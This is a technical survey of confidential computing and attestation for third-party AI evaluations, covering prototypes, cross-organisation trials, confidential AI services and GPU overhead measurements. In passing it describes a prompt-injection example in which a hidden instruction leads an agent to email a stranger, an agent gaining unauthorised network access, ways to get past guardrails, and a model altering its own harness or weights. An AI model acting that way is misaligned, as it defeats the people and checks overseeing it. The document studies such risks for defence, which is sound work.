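EVOLVE rewrites the program during compilation so that almost every instruction that could alter the protected data first goes through a small monitor in the virtual machine's firmware. The monitor keeps a flag, initially 1, and changes it to 0 if any code outside the requested operation tries to write to the output. The signed report includes the flag and the hashes of the input and output, so a verifier can reject a run in which something interfered.

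EVOLVE runs on unmodified Intel hardware, but its tests used very small models. Requests took 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for simple neural networks. Neither figure is a good guide to the slowdown for a language model, which runs mostly on a GPU.

### Recording what an agent did

A hash of the final score reveals little about how an agent reached that score. An agent works in steps, calling tools such as a terminal or an email program and using the results to decide what to do next. If it scores zero on a hacking test, an outsider would want to know whether it tried and failed or whether somebody had disconnected its tools.

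Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, describe a protected machine that records such steps. They designed it for regulatory sandboxes, the supervised environments that the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up so that companies can test AI systems before release. KNOX has three main parts:

- A planning model reads the user's request and writes a manifest, which lists the tool calls it expects in order, the operating-system functions that those tools need, the relevant regulations and the conditions for stopping.
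- A monitor compares each action that the agent proposes with the manifest, and blocks any that do not match.
- An attested execution graph records every proposed action, the monitor's decision and the output of each tool.

Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise a report and email the summary to an auditor. The manifest allows one terminal command and one email to the auditor's address. If a hidden instruction in the report leads the agent to try to email a stranger, the hash of the proposed call won't match the manifest, so the monitor will block the email and record the attempt.

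The graph is a chain of hashes. For step *i*, the machine hashes the record of that step to get *mᵢ*, and combines it with the step's number and the previous link:

> cᵢ = H( cᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ mᵢ )

If somebody later deletes step 5 or swaps it with step 6, every link from that point on changes, including the last. When several agents work in parallel, a second hash covers the shape of the graph, so nobody can remove an agent's whole branch unnoticed. The hardware signs only the last link and the hash of the shape, which together commit to the entire record.

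A verifier checks the hardware signatures, recalculates the chain and confirms the hashes of the planner, agent and judge models. It then compares each permitted action with the manifest and checks that no branch is missing. It can do this offline, and several regulators can check the same record independently.

#### Tests with simulated tools

The prototype ran on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100. The agents used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B or Ministral-3-14B, and Qwen3.5-9B acted as both planner and judge. The researchers took 333 tools from an existing benchmark and turned them into functions that returned placeholder replies, so no agent sent a real email or changed a real account. They created 400 test cases and grouped them into workloads of up to six tasks and six agents.

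The monitor blocked every tool call that did not match the manifest and allowed every one that did, as expected of a program that compares two hashes. The researchers scored only cases where an agent attempted a forbidden action, so the results do not show how often agents misbehave.

Operating-system functions were harder to control because a compromised tool can call them without going through the monitor. In a set of 100 cases, the monitor alone stopped 74% of violations. Adding restrictions in the Linux kernel raised this to 100%.

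Decisions about privacy law were less reliable because they depended on the judge model. The judge blocked all the unlawful disclosures by the Llama and Ministral agents but only 81.8% of those by the Gemma agent. It also blocked 4% to 10% of lawful disclosures. The attestation proves which judge gave a verdict but does not prove that the verdict was correct.

KNOX added less than 1% to the running time in every test. The hardware signature took about 4 milliseconds, and running all the checks together added at most 0.42%. These figures exclude the overhead of confidential mode and the one-time hashing of the weights.

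#### Using the record for a safety test

KNOX attests that an agent followed a plan, but a test of dangerous capabilities usually has to let the agent choose its own steps. KNOX would block an agent that left the plan to take an unexpected route into a practice network, even though finding such routes is the skill the evaluator wants to measure. An evaluator could keep the execution graph and replace the strict plan with broader limits, such as confining the agent to the practice network, though Duddu and colleagues did not test this.

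Duddu and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, as an example of an agent gaining unauthorised network access. They argue that KNOX's records would let a verifier confirm that the kernel had blocked such access. But they acknowledge that the hardware quote does not directly show that the kernel restrictions were installed. They propose measuring those restrictions in one of the processor's runtime registers, but leave this to future work.

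A verifier also needs the graph's contents, including the tool calls and replies, to recalculate its hashes. In a test of hacking or biology skills, those contents could be dangerous or reveal the questions. The public might therefore have to rely on an auditor with permission to read them.

### Attesting the checks but not the model

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) require less of the hardware in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. A guardrail is a program that screens an agent's inputs, tool calls or replies for harmful content. Developers often say their agents have one, but users can't check. The researchers, from Sahara AI and the University of Southern California, put an open-source guardrail in an AWS Nitro enclave, and the hardware attests that the guardrail ran before a reply went out.

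At start-up, the enclave measures the guardrail and the program around it. It then loads the developer's private agent without measuring it. All the agent's model calls go through the guardrail. A user can check the signature, compare the measurement with the public source code, and confirm that the reply's hash matches the attested one.

The team tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Both GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard, which screened for harmful content, ran outside the enclave on services that the program called. The attested code can specify which services it calls and check that it has reached them, but the hardware cannot show which weights those services used.

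Verification detected every simulated attack, including ten changes to the guardrail's code, 100 altered attestations and 100 altered replies. Guardrail checks and replies took 25% to 38% longer than on an unprotected server, and each attestation took another tenth of a second. The enclave had to hold all its software in memory, so it needed a larger server. That server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the price of a small machine that could run the agent without an enclave.

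Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the attestation as proof of safety. Guardrails make mistakes, and in the researchers' tests Llama Guard caught only 54% of unsafe content. A malicious developer can also study the open-source guardrail and design an agent to get past it. If the unmeasured agent can run commands inside the enclave, it might bypass the guardrail altogether. They suggest allowing developers to load only text prompts and asking users to insist on guardrails that the wider community has tested.

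Another weakness of the demonstration on the messaging service Telegram is that its attestation covers the agent's reply but not the user's question, so a genuine "No, that is not safe" could appear under a question nobody asked. In the general design, the attestation can cover both.

An evaluator could use the same arrangement when a developer refuses to load its weights into a shared machine. The harness would run in a cheap CPU enclave and send its questions to the developer's ordinary service. The certificate would show that nobody had edited the scoring script, or the replies after they arrived. It would not show that the replies came from the committed model. The developer would also see the questions.

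### How far these tests are from a frontier model

None of these prototypes tested a frontier model inside the protected machine. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters in PAL\*M and 14 billion in KNOX, both small enough for one GPU. PAL\*M's design assumes that the weights fit in the GPU's memory, which was 94 GB on the H100 used. The hypothetical 1 TB model in the earlier example would need several GPUs. The Gemini trial by Trask and colleagues came closer, using a proprietary model on a machine with a single H100.

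In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* called for "significant efficiency improvements" before confidential evaluations would be practical for frontier models. PAL\*M's results suggest that hashing and signing will not be the main obstacle, since they take up a small share of any test that lasts hours. These prototypes did not test whether the rest of the system performs as well across many linked GPUs.

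| Prototype | Hardware | Largest model inside | What the evidence covers | GPU inside the boundary? | Agents? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits, by Schnabl and colleagues | AWS Nitro, CPU only | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits | Model, test code, questions and result | No | No | About 48 times the price of an ordinary GPU |
| PAL\*M, by Chantasantitam and colleagues | Intel TDX and one H100 | Llama-3.1-8B | Model, tokenizer, test set, score and GPU attestation | Yes | No | Evaluations took up to 13% longer, on top of confidential mode |
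| KNOX, by Duddu and colleagues | Intel TDX and an H100 | Ministral-3-14B | Models, manifest, and every action, decision and tool output | Yes | Yes, with simulated tools | Less than 1% extra time, on top of confidential mode and hashing the weights |
| Proof-of-Guardrail, by Jin and colleagues | AWS Nitro, CPU only | None; outside services ran the models | Guardrail program and reply, with the question optional | No | Yes, but the agent itself is unmeasured | 25% to 38% extra time; 18.5 times the hourly server price |

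## Trials between organisations and confidential AI services in use

In the laboratory prototypes, one research team acted as all the parties. In a real evaluation, two organisations that do not fully trust each other have to agree on what will run, and each has to send secret material to a machine that the other may control. A few groups have tried this since 2024. Technology companies also run confidential AI services, in which a customer's software checks an attestation before sending any data. These services show that attested AI can work outside the laboratory, although they are meant to protect privacy, not to certify test results.

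### The 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK institute

OpenMined is a non-profit that develops software for computing on data without disclosing it. In 2024 it ran a pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the pilot as, to their knowledge, the first practical test of protected H100s for an AI evaluation across two organisations.

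The pilot put no real secrets at risk. It used GPT-2, an old model with public weights, in place of one of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's secret test items.

Anthropic and the institute each set up a small cluster of servers running PySyft, OpenMined's software, which stores an organisation's material and controls how others may use it. A third machine, on Microsoft's Azure cloud, combined an AMD processor using SEV-SNP with an H100. To connect the three, the parties had to change their firewall rules and approve each connection. The evaluation then went as follows:

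1. Each side supplied a mock version of its material. This was invented data in the same format as the real thing, so a mock test set might have the right columns but meaningless questions.
2. A researcher used the mocks to write and try out the evaluation code, then submitted it with rules about what it could use, how it would run and who would receive the output.
3. Staff on both sides reviewed the code and the rules. They could check the protected machine's attestation through Microsoft's and NVIDIA's services before signing their approval.
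4. The two clusters sent the model and the data to the protected machine over an encrypted channel. The machine ran the code, returned the results to the researcher and shut down.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and delivering the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People's work took the remaining time, about 96% of the total, even though they were reviewing a very simple computation. A real evaluation would need hours of computing, but its code would also take much longer to review.

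The 28 minutes also exclude time spent before the call. The team had named the time each organisation needed to get internal approvals as one of its measures of success, but the team's report doesn't give that figure.

The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can agree on a joint computation and run it without handing their files to each other. It provides weak evidence about security, because nobody attacked the system, and little evidence about scale. The researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. Trask and colleagues were working on a way to conceal it. They warned that in a large cluster, the timing of messages between GPUs might leak information about a model.

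Participants found the process too technical and asked for something like the padlock a web browser shows for a secure connection. That would help people who only want to know whether the checks passed, but somebody would still have to decide which harness and model the padlock stood for.

### The Gemini trials

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 pilot missed the main goal, which was for two organisations to protect material that was actually confidential. The trials with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite reached that goal in 2026, and Isaac, Messing and Lum announced them for Google DeepMind that August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI ran one trial with MLCommons' unused prompts. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another with its own private prompts for eliciting content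 that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

Using real secrets raised a problem that the 2024 pilot had avoided. Both sides are supposed to approve the code, but the code that runs a proprietary model contains trade secrets, and an evaluator's scoring code may as well. PySyft lets each side hide the sensitive parts, provided that the hidden code uses only functions from an approved list. The list would include adding two arrays of numbers, for instance, but not opening a network connection, so the other side can be confident that the hidden code does not send its data anywhere.

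Google could not meet this condition because Gemini's code depended on proprietary functions, and replacing them all with open ones would have been too much engineering work for the project. Some of the code therefore could not be inspected. Trask and colleagues report that AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

Even a complete list of approved functions would protect the secrecy of the prompts better than the integrity of the result. Hidden code that can only do arithmetic cannot send a prompt out, but it can still change the answer, for example by making the model less likely to choose words that occur in instructions for making a weapon. An evaluator could ask an auditor whom both sides trust to read the hidden parts. The evaluator could also compare the protected model's answers to harmless prompts with the public version's, though this would miss code that reacted only to dangerous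 topics.

The trials also did not meet their own design's requirement that outsiders be able to rebuild every layer of software above the chip maker's firmware and get the same hash. Google's operating system for these machines has open source code and published reference values, but each build takes a private signing key as an input, so outsiders cannot reproduce it.

The trials lack several parts of the certificate that an attested evaluation would need to serve as public evidence. AVERI decrypted the model's answers and its staff judged them, so the hardware did not sign a score. The report by Trask and colleagues mentions no hash of the weights published in advance and gives no scores. These omissions are understandable because the trials were meant to keep the questions secret from Google and the weights secret from the evaluators. The attestation helped the participants decide whether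 to upload their material, but it gives readers little information about how safe the model is.

Trask and colleagues speculate that the same technology could help with tests of very capable models. They suggest that if a model tried to alter its harness or its own weights, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt immediately. Ordinary attestation would not detect such a change, so the machine would need an additional monitor, such as the one in EVOLVE.

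As in 2024, the team found that the main bottleneck was legal agreements and code review rather than computing. Standard contracts and a harness that several evaluators had already approved might save more time than faster hardware. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed in March to research confidential evaluations with OpenMined. The findings are meant to inform voluntary standards.

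### A larger model, with access to its internals

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single H100, whose 80 GB of memory could not hold the largest models. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran a much larger model, GLM-5.1, with about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs in confidential mode. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes the trial. Both authors work for Tinfoil, which supplied the platform, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

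Pour Demain wanted to examine the model's internal activity as well as its answers. It used vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies the numbers passing between a model's layers. This access could help an evaluator find a concealed capability, which an attestation of the final score cannot reveal.

Confidential mode made GLM-5.1 about 33% slower with the tool attached, compared with about 7% in ordinary use. The tool forces the processor to send instructions to the GPU one at a time, and each exchange between the two chips takes longer in confidential mode. A redesigned tool could probably avoid much of the delay, but even a 33% slowdown would be tolerable for most safety tests.

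The trial shows that an instrumented evaluation can run on a protected machine with a model of roughly frontier size. But GLM-5.1 has public weights, so no developer had to trust the machine with secret ones. A developer with a private model might hesitate to allow such an evaluation, because internal activity reveals more about a model than its answers do. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that would give evaluators signals from this activity without the raw weights. It also proposes limits on what may leave the machine, though stricter limits would let an evaluator learn less about hidden capabilities.

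### How far an outsider could check Google's machines

The trials relied on attestation but did not examine it closely. The security firm Census Labs did examine it closely in 2025, on an early version of the type of machine that the Gemini trials later used. The machine ran on Google's cloud and had an Intel TDX processor and an H100 GPU. Census Labs' *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) follows the evidence from the processor's keys to the GPU's report.

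| Part of the system | What the team could check | What it had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's quoting program, which signs the processor's report | It rebuilt the program from source and got the hash that Intel's signed version has | Intel's handling of the keys |
| Intel's TDX module, which isolates the virtual machine | The quote contains its hash | The contents, since Intel offered no way to rebuild it |
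| Google's start-up firmware for the virtual machine | A Google tool reproduced the expected measurement | The contents, since Google did not publish the source |
| Linux kernel and start-up options | A runtime register matched the expected value exactly | Another register, whose value the team did not calculate in advance |
| GPU firmware | NVIDIA's service accepted the GPU's evidence | The contents of NVIDIA's closed firmware |
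| NVIDIA's kernel driver | Nothing through the GPU's report | The driver, unless the processor's measurements cover it |

An outsider could confirm that much of the system was in a known state, but could not always find out what the known software did. This may have improved since April 2025. For an evaluation, the gaps in the firmware matter less than a gap in the harness would, because many customers use the same firmware and a developer would find it hard to alter for one test. This is less reassuring if the cloud provider is also the developer, as in the Gemini trials.

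Intel's service for checking both chips together did not work on Google's cloud at the time, so the team linked the evidence manually. The client sent a random number to the virtual machine, which created a new encryption key and a certificate for that key. The machine put the random number and the certificate's hash into the signed quote. After checking the quote, the client used the certificate to open an encrypted connection and requested the GPU's attestation over that connection.

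This procedure connects the GPU's report to the virtual machine that passed it on. It depends on trustworthy software in that machine, because the machine generated the random number for the GPU's report. A malicious program could have reused an earlier number and returned an old report. The verifier therefore has to check the processor's measurements first, and ideally it would also supply the GPU's random number.

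CENSUS also found that Intel can derive the private key that vouches for a processor's attestation key. Intel could in principle alter a quote and sign it again, and the certificates would still look valid. CENSUS considers this unlikely. A bug in Intel's checking service is a more ordinary risk, and CENSUS found and reported one during the tests. It advises customers to compare the service's verdict with the original quote.

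The virtual machine crashed when the team installed a newer NVIDIA driver than the deployment guide specified. An evaluator who insisted on the latest driver for security reasons might therefore be unable to run the test, so the parties would need to agree on a version that is both secure and stable.

Where the disk's encryption key is kept matters more. An outside key broker like those described earlier can hold it, or the virtual machine can create a key and seal it so that only the same machine in the same state can recover it. A sealed key is simpler and works without a network, but nobody outside can revoke it, so a developer could restart the machine and repeat a secret test without asking the evaluator.

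### What users of confidential services can verify

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. At launch, Apple said the servers ran on its own chips. Apple publishes the software image for each release and records its measurement in a public log. A phone encrypts its request only for servers that attest to running software in the log. Researchers can inspect the images for code that would store users' data, although Apple released the source code for only some components.

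An outsider can verify that a server runs software that Apple has published, as long as Apple's hardware correctly reports what is running. But Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the service, so the usual argument that a cheating operator would need the chip maker's help does not apply.

Meta's Private Processing, which provides AI features for WhatsApp messages, uses hardware closer to what this report has discussed. Its 2025 design combines confidential virtual machines with GPUs in confidential mode. Before a phone sends any messages, it compares the service's measurements with a record that an outside company keeps, so Meta alone cannot approve new software in secret. The protection depends on the phone reaching the machine whose attestation it checked. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers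 have found a weakness in that link which affects Private Processing.

Most people cannot inspect a software image, so they depend on specialists. NCC Group (2025) put ten consultants and 100 person-days into reviewing Google's Private AI Compute, a similar service on Google's TPU chips. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* that the Canadian developer Cohere plans to publish the full software behind its confidential service so that auditors can check that it does not log or leak customers' data. An evaluation harness would need a comparable review. The harness would be much smaller than a whole cloud service but would change more often.

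#### Anthropic's published design

Pattern Labs and Anthropic published principles and a reference design in June 2025, but Anthropic has not described a running service. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still referred to the design as a published technical approach, while describing Microsoft's equivalent on Azure as a service. Outsiders can study Anthropic's design, but it gives them no attestation to check.

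The design centres on a small program that runs in a TEE, decrypts the model's weights and the user's data, and produces the answers. A key service releases the key to the weights only after checking the program's attestation. One recommendation is to make the program's source available to every party. The suggested safeguards against a builder adding a hidden function are reproducible builds, comparison of the finished program with its source, or use of a program that a third party has built and checked.

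One feature that would limit its use for evaluations is that the program is deliberately generic and can load many different models. This makes the program easier to review, but its launch measurement does not identify the model, so an evaluation would have to add the hash of the weights.

The design also treats a user's ability to verify the program as optional. If users can't verify it, the service may still keep data confidential, but they have to trust the model's owner. That might be acceptable to a company that already has a contract with Anthropic, but not to an outsider checking an evaluation. The design does not cover the connections between GPUs, which a large model needs to run.

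Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a risk that would also apply to any long-running evaluation scheme. After engineers replace a flawed version of the program, an attacker may restart the old version and use it to obtain the key. The old program still produces a genuine attestation, so the key service has to stop accepting its hash.

### From attested serving to attested evaluation

None of these services is designed to have the hardware sign the result of a safety evaluation. A phone that connects to Private Cloud Compute or Private Processing can verify that the server runs approved software, but not whether anybody has tested the model for dangerous capabilities or how it scored. Tinfoil's attestation also identifies the model's weights.

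An evaluator could still use such a service to keep its questions hidden from the developer. The earlier suggestion of running the harness in a separate enclave and querying the developer's ordinary service would expose them. If the confidential service attested the hash of its weights with each answer, the harness could record the hashes and sign them with the score. The result would apply to the model as customers receive it, including any filters in the measured software. The developer would have to accept dangerous questions that its staff could not read, and would probably want to know in advance which evaluator was sending them.

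No published trial appears to have gone that far with a frontier developer's private model. The Gemini trials came closest, with real secrets on both sides, but they used a small model, left some code unread and had people judge the answers outside the machine. Trask and colleagues name evaluations across many linked H100 or B200 GPUs as their next milestone, because frontier models are becoming too large for single machines.

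## Measurements of the performance cost

Running a model in confidential mode, with both the CVM and the GPU protected, makes it slower. Published estimates of the lost speed range from almost nothing to more than a third, mostly because the studies used different software and ran different workloads. On a well-configured server with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, the loss is a few percent, which is too small to rule out most attested evaluations.

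### Where the time goes

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) timed large matrix multiplications, the main operation in a language model, on a Blackwell B300 and found that they ran at 99.8% of normal speed in confidential mode. A firewall protects the GPU's own memory, so the chip doesn't need to encrypt and decrypt data as it calculates.

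The delays occur when data moves between chips. On the B300, encrypting the route from the CVM to the GPU cut the copying speed for a single program from 55 to 11 GB per second. This slows model loading but matters much less afterwards, because the weights stay on the GPU and each new token is only a few bytes.

Small copies cause a different problem. Serving software normally copies out the latest tokens while the GPU works on the next ones. In confidential mode, the software has to wait for each copy to finish, and the GPU may sit idle in the meantime.

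Encryption also adds a fixed delay to each command the CPU sends to tell the GPU which small program to run next. A model may need nearly 200 of these commands for each step, in which it produces one token for every request in progress.

Models spread over several GPUs also slow down when the traffic between the GPUs is encrypted, as it is on Blackwell chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* found that direct transfers between these chips lost 11% to 18% of their speed, and that a small message took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

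The fixed delays take up a smaller share of the total time when each step takes longer, as it does with a larger model or with many requests at once. A small model answering one question at a time therefore tends to lose the largest share of its speed.

### The paired Blackwell study

The most carefully controlled figures come from the same study, in which Asad and Grunseid used a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel processors with TDX. They ran each workload with confidential mode on and again with it off, using the same GPUs, disks and model files, so differences between the two runs should come from confidential mode or from chance.

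| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One GPU, patched software | Under 1% of throughput |
| One GPU, stock software | 34% to 39% of throughput |
| Four GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% of throughput |
| Eight GPUs, well configured | About 3% of throughput |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% more time |

Throughput is the total number of tokens produced per second. The four- and eight-GPU serving results are for MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, handling 32 requests at once, each with 1,024 input tokens and 2,048 output tokens. The researchers ran each test five times in each mode and compared the medians. They made the eight-GPU comparison twice and found losses of 3.6% and 2.8%.

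Most of their other figures come from single runs, which vary by about two percentage points. The same eight-GPU workload appeared to lose 4.8% in one single-run series and 1.1% in another. The order of runs can also affect the measured loss. An early test showed a 16% loss when the actual loss was about 2%, because previous work had left the GPU in a bad state and the team had not restarted the machine.

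The unpatched single-GPU result is for an 8-billion-parameter model running on SGLang, a popular serving program. The main patch moves the copying of finished tokens to a separate worker so the rest of the program can keep running. The result of under 1% is for a 72-billion-parameter model, which would have lost less than the smaller model even without the patch. However, Asad and Grunseid report that the patch cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, matching normal mode. With other input and output lengths, the patched 72-billion-parameter model typically lost 1.2%, and at most 6.5%.

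The patches change the inference engine, the program that runs the model, so somebody has to review them before approving the evaluation software. Confidential mode also disables a timer that some engines use to choose the fastest GPU program for a calculation. If an engine chose a different program as a result, rounding differences could occasionally change the model's answer.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, so they have an interest in reporting low overhead. They did publish the unflattering results for stock software, and the paired design makes the study easy for others to repeat. They did not measure attestation or CVM startup time, although an attested evaluation requires both.

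### Twelve microseconds per command

To find out why stock software loses so much performance in confidential mode, Asad and Grunseid wrote a small program that imitates a language model without the usual serving software. Each command took 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode.

Their program sent about 181 commands per step. Software can avoid nearly all of these by recording the sequence once, as a "CUDA graph", and then replaying it on the GPU with a single command.

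| Time per step | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate commands | 2,644 microseconds | 6,358 microseconds | 2.41 |
| Bundled commands | 2,500 microseconds | 2,589 microseconds | 1.04 |

Bundling saved 59% in confidential mode but only about 5% in normal mode, so developers who work on ordinary GPUs have had less reason to bundle every command.

The 12-microsecond delay accounts for about 58% of the gap, or 2,172 of the 3,714 microseconds measured over 181 commands. A delay of about 20 microseconds per command would account for all of it. Asad and Grunseid describe 12 microseconds as a floor, and they measured about 31 microseconds per command with eight GPUs in confidential mode. Multiplying the number of commands by 12 microseconds therefore gives a minimum estimate of the added time.

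The estimate was more accurate for vLLM, a widely used inference engine that bundles only some of its commands. vLLM sends about 185 commands per step, so at 12 microseconds each, confidential mode should add about 2.22 milliseconds to each step. It added 2.28 milliseconds.

Yin and Wang attribute the slowdown to small copies instead. When they profiled a 27-billion-parameter model on a B300, 1,138 small copies accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost. Turning off command bundling slowed the model equally in both modes, which they take as evidence that commands are not the cause. The two teams used different GPUs and workloads, so both could be right about their own systems. Yin and Wang inferred how long copies took from timings inside the CVM, and their profiler may have counted time that copies spent waiting for earlier work to finish.

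Both teams recovered much of the loss by changing software, so an evaluator doesn't have to settle this dispute. Yin and Wang changed one setting so that vLLM no longer tried to overlap copying with the next step. This raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 in normal mode, and reduced the loss from 21% to 9%.

### Results from the H100 and other studies

Zhu, Yin and colleagues published an early benchmark of the H100 in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). When answering one request at a time, an 8-billion-parameter model lost 6.9% of its throughput and a 14-billion-parameter model lost 4.6%. A 70-billion-parameter model had no measurable loss, but it produced only about 2.5 tokens per second, so a short fixed delay would hardly have shown. The two smaller models took 18% to 19% longer to produce their first token.

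In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues found similar losses of 4.4% to 7.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model. They compared two types of virtual machine with H100s rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which gave them less control than Asad and Grunseid had on a single server.

Later studies found larger losses, partly because of how they calculated the percentages. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, report that throughput drops by 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. But they divided the difference between normal and confidential speeds by the confidential speed. Relative to normal mode, the losses were 15.0% and 17.5%.

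Schambach and colleagues seem to have done the same in their tests of an 8-billion-parameter model on an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. They report throughput overheads of 62.8% with one request at a time and 35.0% with 64 at a time. Losing 62.8% of throughput would have nearly tripled the time between tokens, but they report that this time rose by at most 73.9%, so the true losses were probably about 39% and 26%. These are still large, perhaps because the team used highly optimised software that left the GPU little work to do between delays.

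| Study | GPU and model | Throughput lost, relative to normal mode |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 2024 | H100; 8 to 70 billion parameters | 0% to 7% |
| Chrapek and colleagues, 2025 | H100; 7 billion | 4.4% to 7.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues, 2026 | H200; 8 billion | Probably 26% to 39% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | H100; 7 and 30 billion | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Yin and Wang, 2026 | B300; 26 to 35 billion, default settings | 13% to 28% |
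| NVIDIA, 2026 | B300; 397 billion, patched software | 1.0% to 7.5% |

NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, which is close to its best result. The average loss across its 14 published measurements is 3.9%. Tinfoil (2026) also tested Blackwell GPUs and found that the time between tokens rose by about 1% with adapted software and about 30% without. When there were few requests at once, it more than doubled.

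All these Blackwell figures come from companies that sell confidential computing or the chips for it. Their agreement supports the general pattern, but no independent group has yet confirmed the lowest figures.

Faster chips can make the relative performance loss worse. Yin and Wang found that one workload lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000, a less powerful Blackwell GPU, and about 26% on a B300. The B300 did the arithmetic faster, so the delays took up a larger share of the total running time. Future GPUs may therefore need better software or faster encrypted connections to keep the relative loss from growing.

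#### A price for how much security?

Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot disabled. Secure Boot prevents a machine from running start-up software that lacks a trusted signature. Without it, someone could start the CVM with an altered operating system, though a verifier could still detect the change from the TDX measurements.

The 15.0% and 17.5% losses are reasonable estimates of how much encryption reduces performance during a run on that machine. Turning on Secure Boot would probably change them little, because it runs at start-up. However, the losses do not represent the full overhead of a secure system. The tested configuration lacked Secure Boot, which many operators would require, and the researchers do not claim that it was fully secure. A complete estimate would also include the work of hashing the model, checking the attestation and reviewing the software.

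### What different evaluations would pay

Confidential mode can slow a multiple-choice test by a large percentage. The model reads a long question and may write only one letter, so most of the work is reading, which creates heavy traffic between GPUs when the model runs on several. In the eight-GPU B200 tests, throughput fell by 14.4% when the model wrote 256 tokens per request, but by only about 1% to 5% when it wrote 2,048. Nobody measured one-letter answers, for which the loss might exceed 14%. Multiple-choice tests are short, however. If 2,000 questions normally take ten minutes, even a 35% loss of throughput adds only about five minutes.

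For a small model, an evaluator might not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter model on recent Intel processors with built-in matrix hardware, protected by TDX. With small batches, a protected H100 cost up to twice as much per token as these processors, but it matched their cost at a batch size of 128. By contrast, the CPU enclave in Attestable Audits, whose software was less well tuned, had a 48-fold cost disadvantage.

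Long agent runs should lose less performance, because agents write a lot and build up long histories. MiniMax-M2.7 showed no measurable loss on eight GPUs with 32,000 tokens of input and 2,048 of output. But long input doesn't guarantee a small loss. In a different four-GPU arrangement with only 256 tokens of output, the loss grew from 9.0% to 14.5% as the input grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

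Agents also pause while they wait for tools. During a pause, the server may move the agent's saved working data to CPU memory to make room for other requests, and it must bring the data back when the agent resumes. Yin and Wang found that this raised the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds in confidential mode. Their change to vLLM's settings reduced it to 413 milliseconds. An evaluator could also keep the data on the GPU if it has enough memory.

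Large batches spread the fixed delays over more tokens, so it helps to run many questions or agents at once. On several GPUs the benefit is limited, because the encrypted traffic grows with the batch. With eight GPUs, the loss levelled off at about 5% for 64 or more simultaneous requests.

The number of GPUs can matter more than confidential mode does. MiniMax-M2.7 on four B200s reached 94% of its throughput on eight. An evaluator who used four would need roughly half as many GPU-hours and would also have less overhead from encrypted traffic.

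#### Loading the model

Loading a model can be very slow if the software is badly suited to confidential mode. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, a 63 GB model, in confidential mode with two loaders. vLLM's standard loader took 287 seconds, and one they had tuned took 8.4 seconds. They call this a 34-fold slowdown, but the ratio compares two loaders in the same mode, so it does not show how much encryption slows loading.

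A 1 TB model would take about 75 minutes to load at the standard loader's rate and just over two minutes at the tuned rate. Hashing it at 1 GB per second would take 17 minutes, much longer than loading it at the tuned rate.

Evaluators should also avoid switching models repeatedly. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested one H100 that answered requests for three models, loading each as needed. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher in normal mode, so confidential mode lost 31% to 41%. Once loaded, the models answered at the same speed in both modes, so the loss came from the loading. A harness that compares three models should finish all its questions for one before loading the next.

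### An evaluation of 1,000 GPU-hours

Suppose an evaluator's agent tests take 1,000 GPU-hours in normal mode, or 125 hours on a server with eight GPUs. If confidential mode reduces throughput by 3%, the tests take 1,000 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 1,031 GPU-hours. If unsuitable software increases the loss to 35%, they take 1,000 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1,538 GPU-hours.

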